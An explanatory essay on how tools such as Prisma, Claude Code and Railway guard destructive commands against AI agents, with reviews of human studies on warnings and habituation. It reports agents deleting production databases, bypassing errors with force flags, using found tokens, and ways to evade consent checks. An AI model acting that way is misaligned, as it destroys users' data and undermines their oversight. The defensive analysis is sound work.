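The Prisma command `prisma migrate dev` applies migrations, which are recorded changes to a database's structure. Until March 2025, if it couldn't apply them cleanly, it prompted for confirmation to reset the database. The prompt warned that all data would be lost and defaulted to no, but typing `y` was enough to erase everything.

In version 6.5, Prisma (2025) removed the `migrate dev` prompt that offered to reset the database, calling it "a mistake" in release notes that don't mention agents. The command instead stopped with an error, and a caller who wanted a reset had to run `prisma migrate reset` separately. This protected people from resetting a database with a careless keystroke. It probably did less to stop agents, because the error message listed `prisma migrate reset` as a workaround, and that command has a `--force` option that skips the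 confirmation.

### The consent variable

Prisma released version 6.15 in August 2025, about five weeks after news broke that an agent on the coding platform Replit had wiped a production database during a code freeze. This version began treating agents differently from people. According to *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* (Burk, 2025), Prisma checks its environment for signs of six popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Replit's own.

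Prisma blocks `prisma migrate reset --force` when it detects that an AI agent is running the command. The error names the agent and gives it instructions, according to *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database* (Sundarani, 2026). The agent must stop, tell the user what it was about to do, and warn that the reset would irreversibly destroy all the data. It must also find out whether the database is for development or production, and ask for explicit consent. If the user agrees, the agent sets the environment variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again.

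The variable is meant to carry the user's consent, but Prisma's *reset*, the official page on the command, doesn't specify what value it must hold. According to the page, "the AI sets" the variable after the user consents, so it records consent without proving it. Even if Prisma required the user's exact words, it couldn't distinguish a copied sentence from an invented one, because it runs as a separate program and has no access to the conversation. Proof would have to reach Prisma through a channel the agent can't write to, such as an approval on the user's phone.

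The refusal is still clearly better than an error that just tells the caller to add `--force`. A model that follows the instructions brings in a person, who may know that the "test copy" is the live database. But a user who relies on the agent's description may agree to the reset anyway.

The instructions also give the model the name of the variable that bypasses the guardrail, so a model that doesn't follow them could set the variable without the user's approval. Prisma evidently considers this a real possibility, because the standing instructions Sundarani recommends for agents tell them to show the guardrail's prompt to the user and "never self-approve it".

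In its accounts of the check, Prisma doesn't report how agents respond to it, in tests or in use. The closest evidence is OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed a reviewer's order to stop far more often than it gave up at an ordinary obstacle. Prisma's message also orders the agent to stop, but unlike the reviewer's order, it describes how to proceed, so we can't infer from OpenAI's finding how often agents would obey Prisma's message.

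The check also worked only if Prisma recognised the agent and the agent chose a guarded command. According to Prisma's release notes, before version 7.9 came out in July 2026, `db push --accept-data-loss` could drop data without triggering the check, and Prisma recognised OpenAI's Codex on macOS but not on Linux. The release added many other agents, along with a general marker that future ones can use to identify themselves. Prisma also removed a reset tool from its MCP server, so that an agent would have to use the command line, where the check applies.

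### No reset command in Prisma 8

Prisma 8 has no reset command. Madden argues that better warnings can't solve the problem, because an agent will bypass a protection if doing so seems to help it reach its goal. On this view, the remedy is to remove the catastrophic action from the tool.

Developers using Prisma 8 describe the tables and fields their application needs in a "contract", and the command `db update` changes a database to match it. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove the field for phone numbers. The agent deletes the field from the contract and runs `db update`. Because the change would destroy data, Prisma stops. If a person is at the keyboard, it prompts them to confirm the change. Otherwise, it returns an error that lists each destructive operation, in this case dropping one column.

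Passing `-y` accepts only the operations in the current plan. Madden contrasts this with the old `--accept-data-loss`, a "blank cheque" for whatever the command turned out to destroy, and with the still more drastic `--force-reset`. An agent could empty a database with `db update` only by first emptying the contract, where a reviewer could see the change.

The list is the most useful part of this design. When an agent dropped 87 tables after a request about one field, such a list would have given it evidence about the effect of that particular call and a strong sign that something was wrong. The agent might still have ignored the list.

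However, `-y` is weaker than a full plan-bound confirmation, because the caller doesn't have to repeat anything from the list. An agent that adds `-y` on its first attempt accepts the operations without seeing them. In July 2026, Prisma's early-access documentation described `-y` as confirming prompts "where the command supports confirmation", which makes it sound like an option a caller might add to any command to keep it from waiting. The same documentation listed a `--dry-run` option, but an agent has to choose to use it.

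Prisma has since added options that require more detail from the caller. Releasebot's *Prisma Release Notes* (2026) shows that by November, `db update` accepted statements such as `--delete GeoPoint.lng`, which names the field to delete. A model can write this by mistake too, but a reviewer can compare it with the user's request, which isn't possible with `-y`. Prisma 8 was still a release candidate then, although Prisma already recommended it over older versions.

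Two other changes address agents' mistakes about which database they are using, and neither needs a danger flag. Prisma 8 plans migrations by comparing two versions of the contract, without connecting to a database. It therefore doesn't need a shadow database, the scratch copy whose address led to the loss of 22 tables in July.

Each database also has a marker that records which version of the contract it satisfies, and each migration specifies the version it starts from. If the two differ, the migration does not run. Madden writes that this stops a migration when the connection address is wrong, but it does so only if the wrong database is at a different version. A migration meant for a test database would still run on a production database at the same version.

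The error messages have also changed. Older ones ended with a suggestion to run `prisma migrate reset`, whereas the new ones give steps that Madden describes as safe for both development and production databases. For example, if no migration leads from the database's current state to the desired one, the message gives instructions for planning one. Agents' habit of doing what an error message suggests made the old flags ineffective. The new messages use the same habit to lead agents to a sensible action.

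Madden's point that an agent can't run a command that doesn't exist needs no experiment. The claim that warnings don't work on agents is much less secure, because it rests on a few public disasters. Prisma itself seems to see some value in warnings, since it extended the consent check to another command in the same month that it published Madden's post, which also promotes the company's paid database hosting. Prisma hasn't published rates of data loss before and after any of these changes, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

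### Claude Code looks for a request from the user

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model-based classifier reviews each tool call before it runs, replacing most permission prompts. Anthropic built it partly in response to accidents its own staff had with agents. One agent deleted remote Git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and another tried to run migrations on a production database.

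Version 2.1.183, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026) covered in June, added rules for particular commands. Anthropic's release note lists them:

| Command | What it can destroy | When auto mode allows it |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd`, `git stash drop` | Work that the user has not committed | The user asked to discard local work |
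| `git commit --amend` | The previous form of the latest commit | The agent made that commit in the same session |
| `terraform destroy`, `pulumi destroy`, `cdk destroy` | A stack, meaning a set of cloud resources | The user asked for that specific stack |

Several of these commands already contain a danger flag, such as `--hard` or the `-f` in `-fd`, but the flag doesn't lift the block. The evidence of intent has to come from the user's request or the session record. If an agent adds `-f` because Git refused a plain `git clean`, the command will still be blocked, whatever other options the agent adds.

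The classifier can also use information that a flag leaves out. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it has access to the state of the repository before it evaluates a command like `git reset --hard`, so it can account for the work the command could destroy.

It can still miss an error caused by a false belief. If a user asks the agent to destroy the staging stack, but the settings for "staging" point at production resources, the command matches the request. Vague requests are difficult too, because "clean the folder" may or may not mean the user wants to discard local work.

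Anthropic is the only one of the three companies to publish measurements. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

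Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have been doing different work.

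The classifier did better than tired people in these figures, but the figures don't compare it with a danger flag or show the separate effect of the rules in version 2.1.183. They also don't show how many legitimate commands the classifier blocked. Anthropic describes an accident that the classifier averted. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

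### Railway delays the deletion

Railway had an undo for deleted volumes before PocketOS lost its database, but a call could bypass it. On the website, according to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, only an administrator could make a destructive change, and they had to pass two-factor authentication if the account used it. Railway then marked the volume for deletion, emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours before destroying it.

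The code that accompanies the description delays a deletion only if the `delayDeletion` parameter is true and the request includes certain details. Otherwise, the deletion runs immediately. This is the reverse of a danger flag, because the caller has to ask for the safe behaviour.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to its API. According to Abdelwahab, it also delayed the deletion of backups, which had appeared unavailable after the agent's call, and promised to review the page where customers create access tokens. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, but Railway described no such step for the API in its statement. A new confirmation would have broken the many deployment scripts that rely on the API to carry out requests without one. The delay lets those scripts run as before.

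Unlike a flag, the delay protects a volume whatever the model believes about it, if the customer notices the deletion in time. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday, and a company that doesn't work weekends could miss it. Even if the customer notices in time, the deletion still causes disruption until someone restores the data.

The code in Railway's earlier post also lets a signal end the wait and delete the volume early. It's unclear from the post whether customers or their agents can send that signal. If they can, the override is a danger flag, and an agent trying to free space quickly might use it.

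Railway also steers agents towards its MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens for projects the user selects. An agent connected to the server could still find a token elsewhere and call the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

### Lost functions, delays and ways around

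Removing a command also removes its legitimate uses. Developers often reset test databases, and Prisma's consent check interrupts even when an agent tries to reset a database it created minutes earlier for the same task. Sundarani recommends a temporary database for such work. One command creates it without an account, and Prisma deletes it after 72 hours. This works well for many tests because the database holds nothing valuable for the agent to destroy. A team that wants to clear a shared development database and keep using it needs another method.

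An agent that can't find a reset command might write `DROP TABLE` statements and send them through an ordinary database program, where Prisma's checks don't apply. This may be less safe than the reset command, and it would reduce the benefit of removing that command. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

External approval takes time. Sundarani describes the delay as "one round trip", which is accurate when the user is at the keyboard, but an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning. Claude Code's classifier avoids most of these waits, though it falls back on manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can also avoid the interruptions by turning the protection off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

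A delayed deletion is a minor inconvenience to the customer, unless the data has to disappear at once. It could also confuse an agent, which might see a success message and then find the volume still there. In August 2026, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway's API reported successful deletions that had no effect. The cause may have been unrelated to the delay, but an agent in that position might well look for a more forceful way to delete the volume.

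All these protections have less effect if the agent holds credentials for the database. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with those credentials from opening a direct connection and running any command. Prisma 8 can block some dangerous queries, such as one that deletes every row in a table, but only when they pass through Prisma. If a query bypasses Prisma, it can report afterwards that the structure of the database no longer matches its records. Prisma's own *MCP server* also lists a tool that lets agents execute SQL queries directly on a customer's database.

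Prisma plans to keep the credentials away from the agent. In July 2026, it announced a service that would run migrations remotely for customers who host their databases with Prisma. The agent would hold only a token for requesting a migration, and the service could first test the change on a copy of the production database. An agent could still request a migration that deletes the wrong table, but the service would back up the database immediately before running it.

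## Studies of programmers who use hazardous interfaces

Human programmers have worked with danger flags for far longer than agents have, and researchers have tested these flags in controlled experiments. In the experiment most like a tool warning its caller, programmers who saw the warning corrected insecure code in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 1 of 22 for programmers who didn't see it. But other studies found programmers who turned off protections to get rid of an error, or who copied code in which someone else had already done so.

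Nearly all this research concerns security, where the damage comes when an attacker later exploits the code. The programmer's error is still comparable to an accidental harmful call, because nobody tricked the programmer into making it.

### An option that looked like a switch

When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate with its name. The program should check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that the name matches the intended server. Without the second check, an attacker who can intercept the connection can use a valid certificate for another website to pose as a bank.

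In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012) tested certificate checks in software other than web browsers. They posed as the server and presented certificates that the software should have rejected. The software that connected anyway included a banking app, payment libraries from Amazon and PayPal, and several chat programs. The researchers then examined the code to find the cause.

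In Amazon's and PayPal's PHP libraries, the cause was an option in cURL, a popular library for transferring data. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` turns the first check on or off and takes true or false. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` looks similar but takes a number. With the default, 2, cURL compares the names, while with 1 it only checks that the certificate contains a name. Amazon's programmers tried to turn the name check on by setting the option to `true`, but cURL received this as 1, which turned off a check that was on by default.

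In April 2012, PayPal changed both options in its library from `FALSE` to `TRUE`. The new settings looked right but still left the name unchecked, so the error was harder to notice than before.

Georgiev and colleagues called this interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), who maintains cURL, replied in a mailing-list post that the criticism was due to this one option having three values instead of two.

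These programmers misunderstood what an argument does, and a clear name can correct that kind of mistake. The researchers suggested describing an option by its consequences, for example "Anyone can impersonate the server. Ok or not?" They didn't test this wording, but a programmer trying to turn on a protection would be unlikely to answer yes.

Python's standard modules for fetching web pages didn't check certificates at the time. A bright pink box on the front page of one module's documentation warned of this, but programmers still used such modules, including in a Mozilla project that connected to PayPal. We don't know whether they read the warning and ignored it or never opened the page.

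*API Blindspot* (2018) similarly found in an experiment that developers solved programming puzzles less accurately when a function in the puzzle had a security hazard that was easy to overlook. The difference was larger for functions that handle input and output, and in more complex code.

### Switching off a check to clear an error

Many programmers disabled the certificate check on purpose. According to Georgiev and colleagues, this seemed to be developers' preferred solution to any problem with these libraries. One developer wrote in a forum post that they wanted their program to accept every certificate because it kept failing with an error and only ever connected to one server. In another post, a reader thanked the writer of a tutorial on disabling the check, saying it had solved the biggest problem in their project.

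This is much like an agent adding `--force` because the last attempt failed. The researchers chose the posts as typical examples and didn't count them, so we can't say how often programmers behave this way.

Programmers also leave overrides in place after they stop needing them. A developer may reasonably skip the certificate check when testing against a server with a self-signed certificate, but the researchers found that developers forget to restore the check before release. They suspected this had happened in Chase bank's Android app, where a replacement for the standard check returned without checking who had issued the certificate. A flag in a tool call normally affects only that call, but an agent can make it permanent by writing it into a script.

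### Libraries that leave less to choose

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, studied encryption libraries, which developers can easily misuse by writing code that runs but doesn't protect the data. They assigned each of 256 Python developers one of five libraries and asked them to complete short programming tasks, such as encrypting a text or storing a key. PyCrypto and M2Crypto required developers to choose technical settings. The other three, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, aimed to simplify encryption by making most of those choices for them.

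On the simpler tasks, the odds that a working solution was also secure were 11 to 25 times as high with the three simplified libraries as with PyCrypto. When encrypting a text with a single shared key, PyCrypto users used a weak algorithm 17 times, a weak mode 23 times, and a fixed starting value that should have been random 29 times. The researchers recorded none of these errors for the simplified libraries. These results support Prisma's decision to remove its reset command, since a programmer can't choose a dangerous setting that the library doesn't offer.

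But removing choices didn't guarantee that programmers could complete their tasks. Keyczar had the highest share of secure solutions, but its users produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure. Its documentation was poor, and it made some tasks awkward. The researchers point out that developers who give up on such a library might switch to one like PyCrypto.

Designers also can't always tell which interface people will find easier. Mindermann, Keck and Wagner (2018) had 28 students use two encryption libraries for the programming language Rust, and the students were more successful with the one the researchers had judged less usable.

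cryptography.io also contains a warning name. It has a simple layer called "recipes" and a lower-level layer called "hazmat", short for hazardous materials. It was the only library whose users wrote less secure code for tasks with a public and a private key than for tasks with one shared key. Acar and colleagues suggest that this was because the former mostly required the hazmat layer.

The detailed error counts make this less certain. In the tasks with public and private keys, cryptography.io users made no recorded errors in creating keys or encrypting text. All their recorded errors came from checking certificates, a task nobody completed securely with any library, so the difficulty of that task could explain the result.

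The word "hazmat" evidently didn't prevent every mistake. Storing a key under a password also required the lower-level layer, and ten cryptography.io users gave it a fixed value where they should have used a random one. The documentation's example used a random value but didn't explain why the randomness mattered. The study didn't include the same layer under a neutral name, so we can't tell whether the label prevented other mistakes. The label contained no instructions for using the layer safely, and for some tasks the programmers had no safer layer to use instead.

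Across all the libraries, the developers produced 396 working solutions. In 78 of these, or about 20%, the developer believed the code was secure but the researchers rated it insecure. If a tool had asked these developers to confirm that their code was safe, they would presumably have said yes.

### A warning from the tool itself

In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues added warnings to PyCrypto, which had done badly in the previous study. They randomly assigned developers to use either the ordinary library or the modified one for two of the tasks from that study. The results cover 53 developers with an average of almost 16 years' experience.

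In the modified version, a warning appeared when the program used a weak algorithm or mode. It identified the weakness and its possible consequences, showed the line of code responsible, and included secure replacement code and instructions for turning the warning off. The program still ran, so a developer could ignore the warning.

The warning appeared in 11 cases. The developer made the code secure in eight of them, ignored the warning in two, and tried to suppress it in one. Among developers with the ordinary library, 22 solutions would have triggered the warning, and only one of these developers made the code secure.

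This is strong evidence that the warning worked, although the size of the effect is uncertain. With only 11 cases, the true rate of correction could plausibly be from about 40% to 94%. Five other developers left the study after seeing a warning. If we count them as failures, the rate falls to 8 in 16, which is still far above 1 in 22. The participants were unpaid volunteers who had read that the software would protect people in dangerous places, so they may have been more careful than usual. They were also seeing the warning for the first time.

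The warning missed half of the insecure solutions in its own group, mostly because the researchers hadn't covered every kind of mistake. In the encryption task, everyone who saw it correctly judged afterwards whether their code was secure, compared with 66% of the developers in the other group whose code would have triggered it. This suggests that the warning corrected a false belief, and that even those who ignored it had understood it. (In the key-storage task, however, the group with the ordinary library judged its code more accurately.)

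Several differences between the warning and a bare danger flag probably helped. The warning appeared only when the code contained a weakness, whereas every caller of `delete_volume` has to set `confirm`, including those deleting the right volume. It also gave the developer a safe alternative. The program had already run, so the developer had no error to work around. Only one developer tried to turn the warning off, although the message explained how.

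Such a warning would be harder to write for deletions. A weak algorithm is weak in almost any program, so the library can detect the hazard from the call alone. To detect a dangerous deletion, the hosting company's server would have to check the volume first.

Gorski and colleagues had adapted their design from warnings for ordinary computer users. For *Listen to Developers!* (Gorski, Acar and colleagues, 2020), they asked 25 professional developers in focus groups what information would help them.

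### Rust's `unsafe` keyword

Rust's compiler rejects code that could corrupt a program's memory. The compiler can't verify some necessary operations, such as controlling hardware directly, so the programmer has to put them in a block marked `unsafe`. The keyword is both an override flag and a warning name. It permits a few listed operations and leaves the compiler's other checks in place.

Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, analysed more than 85% of the valid Rust libraries available when they began. They found the `unsafe` keyword in 29% of them, and its use had barely increased over the previous ten months. *Fast Summary-based Whole-program Analysis to Identify Unsafe Memory Accesses in Rust* (2023) cites earlier research that gives a range of 21% to 29%, and notes that unsafe code makes up only a small share of the lines in Rust programs.

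Programmers most often used the `unsafe` keyword to call other functions marked `unsafe`. Only 22% of those functions came from libraries written in C, an older language without Rust's checks. Evans and colleagues conclude that most unsafe code comes from Rust programmers who decided to disable the compiler's checks. The programmers didn't necessarily do so for convenience, since some low-level code requires the keyword.

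*Fearless Concurrency?* (2019) counted 6.62 uses of `unsafe` per thousand lines in Servo, a web browser engine. The paper concludes that the compiler's strictness encourages programmers to bypass it, and that they are "very careful" when they do. Both conclusions may be true, but the count doesn't establish either, because careless and careful programmers could use the keyword equally often.

Rust's `unsafe` keyword narrows down where a memory error started, but it doesn't limit where the damage appears. Evans and colleagues give the example of a function that sets the recorded length of a list. The function only changes a number, but if the number is too large, ordinary code elsewhere may later use memory that doesn't belong to the list, so Rust marks the function as `unsafe`. A programmer investigating the error can start with the marked calls, even if the crash happened thousands of lines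 away.

Cui and Xu (2023), in *Is UNSAFE an Achilles' Heel?*, studied 416 unsafe functions in Rust and found that the standard library's descriptions of how to call such functions safely were inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. A programmer who takes the `unsafe` keyword seriously may therefore still not know what to check.

The Rust compiler issues a warning if a block marked `unsafe` contains no unsafe operation, so a programmer who added the keyword everywhere by reflex would get many warnings. Designers of other danger flags could copy this feature. Many tools accept `--force` even when there is nothing to override. If a tool rejected the flag in those cases, an agent that always added it would fail on harmless calls, and the flag would appear in the log only when it had switched off a protection. Nobody in these studies tried this with agents, and it could break existing scripts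 that always include the flag.

### Overrides that arrive with copied code

A programmer can also set a danger flag by copying code that contains it. For *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) collected security-related Android code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They classified 1,161 of 3,834 distinct pieces of code as insecure, then searched for copies in about 1.3 million free Android apps.

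They found insecure code from the site in 196,403 apps, or 15% of those studied. One snippet, which replaces the program's certificate check with one that accepts every certificate, was in 180,388 apps. The other insecure snippets appeared in 43,941 apps, about 3% of those studied.

Readers of the site had posted warnings under some of the insecure code, including the piece in 180,388 apps. Insecure code with a warning appeared in apps more often than insecure code without one. Popular code probably attracted both more warnings and more copying, since insecure answers with a warning had about 16,500 views on average, compared with 10,000 for those without. The study therefore doesn't show that the warnings encouraged copying, or how often the same code would have spread without them.

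The warning was also easy to lose because it was in a comment under the code. Programmers who copied the code left the warning behind, so colleagues who later read the app's code couldn't see it. A warning that is part of a name in the code gets copied with the code. The researchers couldn't prove that every match came from Stack Overflow, because the code on the website and in the apps could have come from somewhere else.

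### Markers that help a reviewer

A danger flag can change what a programmer does, or it can help someone else find the hazard later. The second benefit remains even if the programmer writes `unsafe` out of habit, because a colleague can still search for the word and examine each use. According to Evans and colleagues, Rust's designers allowed unsafe code partly because it would be easy to locate and audit.

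A text search for `unsafe` finds every place in a file where a Rust programmer used the keyword. The insecure code in the Android study had no such marker, which made it much harder to find. Fischer and colleagues labelled 1,360 pieces of code by hand and trained a classifier on them. In the best of its five test rounds, the classifier still missed 19 of 84 insecure pieces.

Reviewers can rely on a marker to find dangerous code only if programmers can't get the same effect without it. Android developers could turn off the name check with a class called `AllowAllHostNameVerifier`, whose name is a clear warning. Among the hand-labelled pieces of code, fewer than ten used that class, while 42 got the same result by writing a check that always returned true. A reviewer searching for "AllowAll" would have missed most of them. Similarly, a reviewer who searches an agent's calls for `--force` would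 miss a deletion sent as a plain web request, like the one at PocketOS.

The marker also has to mean what it appears to mean. A reviewer looking for disabled checks would have noticed `FALSE` in PayPal's old library but approved `TRUE` in the new one, even though that `TRUE` also disabled a check.

Even when a marker is accurate, a reviewer has to judge each marked use. At Servo's rate, 100,000 lines of code would contain about 660 uses of `unsafe`, some with incomplete documentation.

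Hazards can also be in code that the reviewer never opens. Evans and colleagues found unsafe code in 29% of Rust libraries, and the share rose to about half when they included each library's dependencies. They recommended that Rust's central library catalogue make this visible to developers. Reviewers of agents' logs face the same problem when an agent runs a script, because the log may show only `./cleanup.sh` and not the `--force` inside the file.

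## Studies of people who see the same warning repeatedly

In Gorski and colleagues' study, the programmers who corrected their code after a warning from the modified library were seeing that warning for the first time. Warnings usually lose some of their effect with repetition. In one field experiment, the share of people who heeded a standard warning fell from 87% to 55% in three weeks. But people don't always come to ignore warnings they see often. In ordinary use, Firefox users clicked through only 7% of the browser's malware warnings.

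### Habituation, habit and reasoned disregard

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. People who live near a railway stop noticing the trains, for example, without ever deciding to. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, distinguish habituation from habit, which is a learned act that has become an automatic response to a cue because it gets people what they want. Someone who has habituated to a dialog box no longer takes in its text, while someone with a habit clicks "OK" as soon as the box appears. Setting a danger flag by reflex is closer to a habit, since the caller does it because it usually works. (Whether models do anything similar is a separate question.)

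People can also ignore a warning deliberately and with good reason. Suppose a warning appears 1,000 times a year and is right once. If each check takes a minute and missing the one real danger wastes five hours, then checking every time takes 1,000 minutes to save 300. If missing it wastes a hundred hours, checking is clearly worthwhile.

Some people click through a repeated warning because they have stopped noticing it, and others because they have judged that checking isn't worth the effort. Researchers can't tell the two groups apart by counting clicks, but the groups should respond to different remedies. A new design might regain the attention of people who have stopped noticing the warning, but it gives the others no reason to think the warning is right more often. Fewer false alarms or more serious consequences for mistakes would give those people a reason to check, though people who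 have stopped noticing the warning might not notice the change.

### Brain scans and eye movements

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues looked for habituation directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply when people saw a warning for the second time, but it dropped less for a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time. *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016), by the same team, reports scans of 25 people and a mouse-tracking experiment with 80.

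A single session can't show whether attention recovers by the next day, so for the 2018 study, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 young adults on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, the participants rated the severity of 40 warnings, each of which appeared four times among pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others varied between versions that had a symbol, had a red background, jiggled or zoomed in.

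On the first day, participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning. By the fifth day, the average had fallen by about a fifth, to 7.35. Attention partly recovered overnight. Participants looked at 0.37 more points when they first saw a warning each day than when they had last seen it the day before. This was roughly half the loss of about 0.76 points that the study's estimates imply over a day's four viewings. In the brain scans, the recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day.

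The number of points fell about a third more slowly within a day for the varied warnings, and a fifth more slowly from day to day. Variation therefore slowed habituation but did not stop it, and it had no clear effect on overnight recovery. These results measure only attention, and the participants were lying in a scanner with nothing at stake.

### Three weeks of app warnings

The same paper reports a field experiment on whether people act on warnings. For 15 weekdays, 102 students each chose, installed and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones. The apps came from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and the students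 had passed a quiz on this rule.

The students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, a far more realistic number than in the scanner. Both groups rejected 87% of the forbidden apps at the start. After three weeks, the group whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while the group whose warnings changed in appearance rejected 76%.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the decline may have another cause. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so they may have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. Because installing one was equally harmless in both groups, this can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them, but it could explain some or all of the 11 points that the group with varied warnings lost.

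About 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students had good reason to keep reading them. Even a fairly high share of real alarms evidently doesn't prevent habituation.

A danger flag would be hard to vary in this way because scripts and documentation depend on a fixed name. A toolmaker could more easily vary the refusal message.

### Messages that resemble other messages

People can also respond less to a warning because they have seen many similar messages. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made them less likely to accept. Böhme and Köpsell think people had become used to licence agreements they had to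 accept to continue. They inferred this from people's choices and didn't measure attention.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports three later experiments, two in the field and one with brain scans, on how habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings. This can happen even when people know the difference. Making the warnings look or work differently from notifications reduced the effect. On this evidence, a company shouldn't use the same confirmation box for closing a tab and for deleting a customer's data.

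### Browser warnings in ordinary use

Laboratory studies had given security experts a low opinion of browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined what people do outside the laboratory, using more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to users who shared usage data. The table gives the share of these warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

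| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most users did not continue past the warning. This is strong evidence against the view that people click through any warning they see.

The pattern also fits the idea that people heed warnings that are usually right. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list with a negligible rate of false alarms. Certificate warnings often appear because a harmless site is set up badly, so a user who clicks through is often right to do so.

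Repetition alone probably doesn't explain why people clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings three times as often as its malware warnings. Akhawe and Felt's totals imply that copies of Chrome that showed any certificate warnings during the study showed an average of 3.7, compared with 2.8 for malware warnings. That difference seems too small to account for the gap in click-through rates. But a few people could have seen dozens, and nobody knows how many warnings each user had seen in earlier years.

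Akhawe and Felt found signs of fatigue in how users responded to certificate warnings. Warnings about untrusted issuers were the most common type in Chrome, at 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them. Warnings about expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those. Users also decided faster on the common type, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Either habituation or a reasoned belief that the common warning is harmless could produce this pattern.

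The large gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings arises partly because Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. In Firefox, they see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, they see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90%. Toolmakers who compare how often callers set a danger flag could be misled in the same way if one setting covers a whole session in some tools but not in others.

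The warning's design still affected how users responded. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

Adding clicks was less effective. People clicked through Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to get past and Firefox's took one. A certificate warning in Firefox took three clicks, and about 85% of users who reached the third went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change it. A tool that required both `--force` and `--confirm` would add the same kind of step.

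Technical skill didn't guarantee caution. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked through 9%. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, so Linux users had no obvious reason to feel safer.

### Making people look at the important field

An extra step might be more useful if people can't complete it without looking at the key information. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested this idea with a fake installation dialog. They recruited people to review online games, one of which seemed to need a plugin. The dialog listed the plugin's publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft". Of those recruited, 2,277 reached the dialog, and each saw only one version.

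A good dialog would deter people when the publisher is fake but not when it is real. The first two columns of figures are therefore like *p* and *q*, the rates at which a caller sets a danger flag on mistaken and intended calls. The last column comes from a separate experiment on habituation.

| What the dialog did | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher | Noticed a change after many repetitions |
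|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Showed the important field in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Asked people to look at the field and click OK | 55% | 68% | – |
| Moved a highlight to the field and made people wait | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Made people move the mouse across the field | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Made people type the contents of the field | 32% | 60% | 74% |

With the ordinary dialog, people were almost as likely to install software from "Miicr0s0ft" as from Microsoft, so the dialog filtered out hardly anything. Asking them to click OK on a reminder, which is the closest of these designs to a bare confirmation parameter, made only a modest difference. The designs that made people wait or type roughly halved installations from the fake publisher, and cost few from the real one. (The result for the mouse movement alone wasn't statistically clear.)

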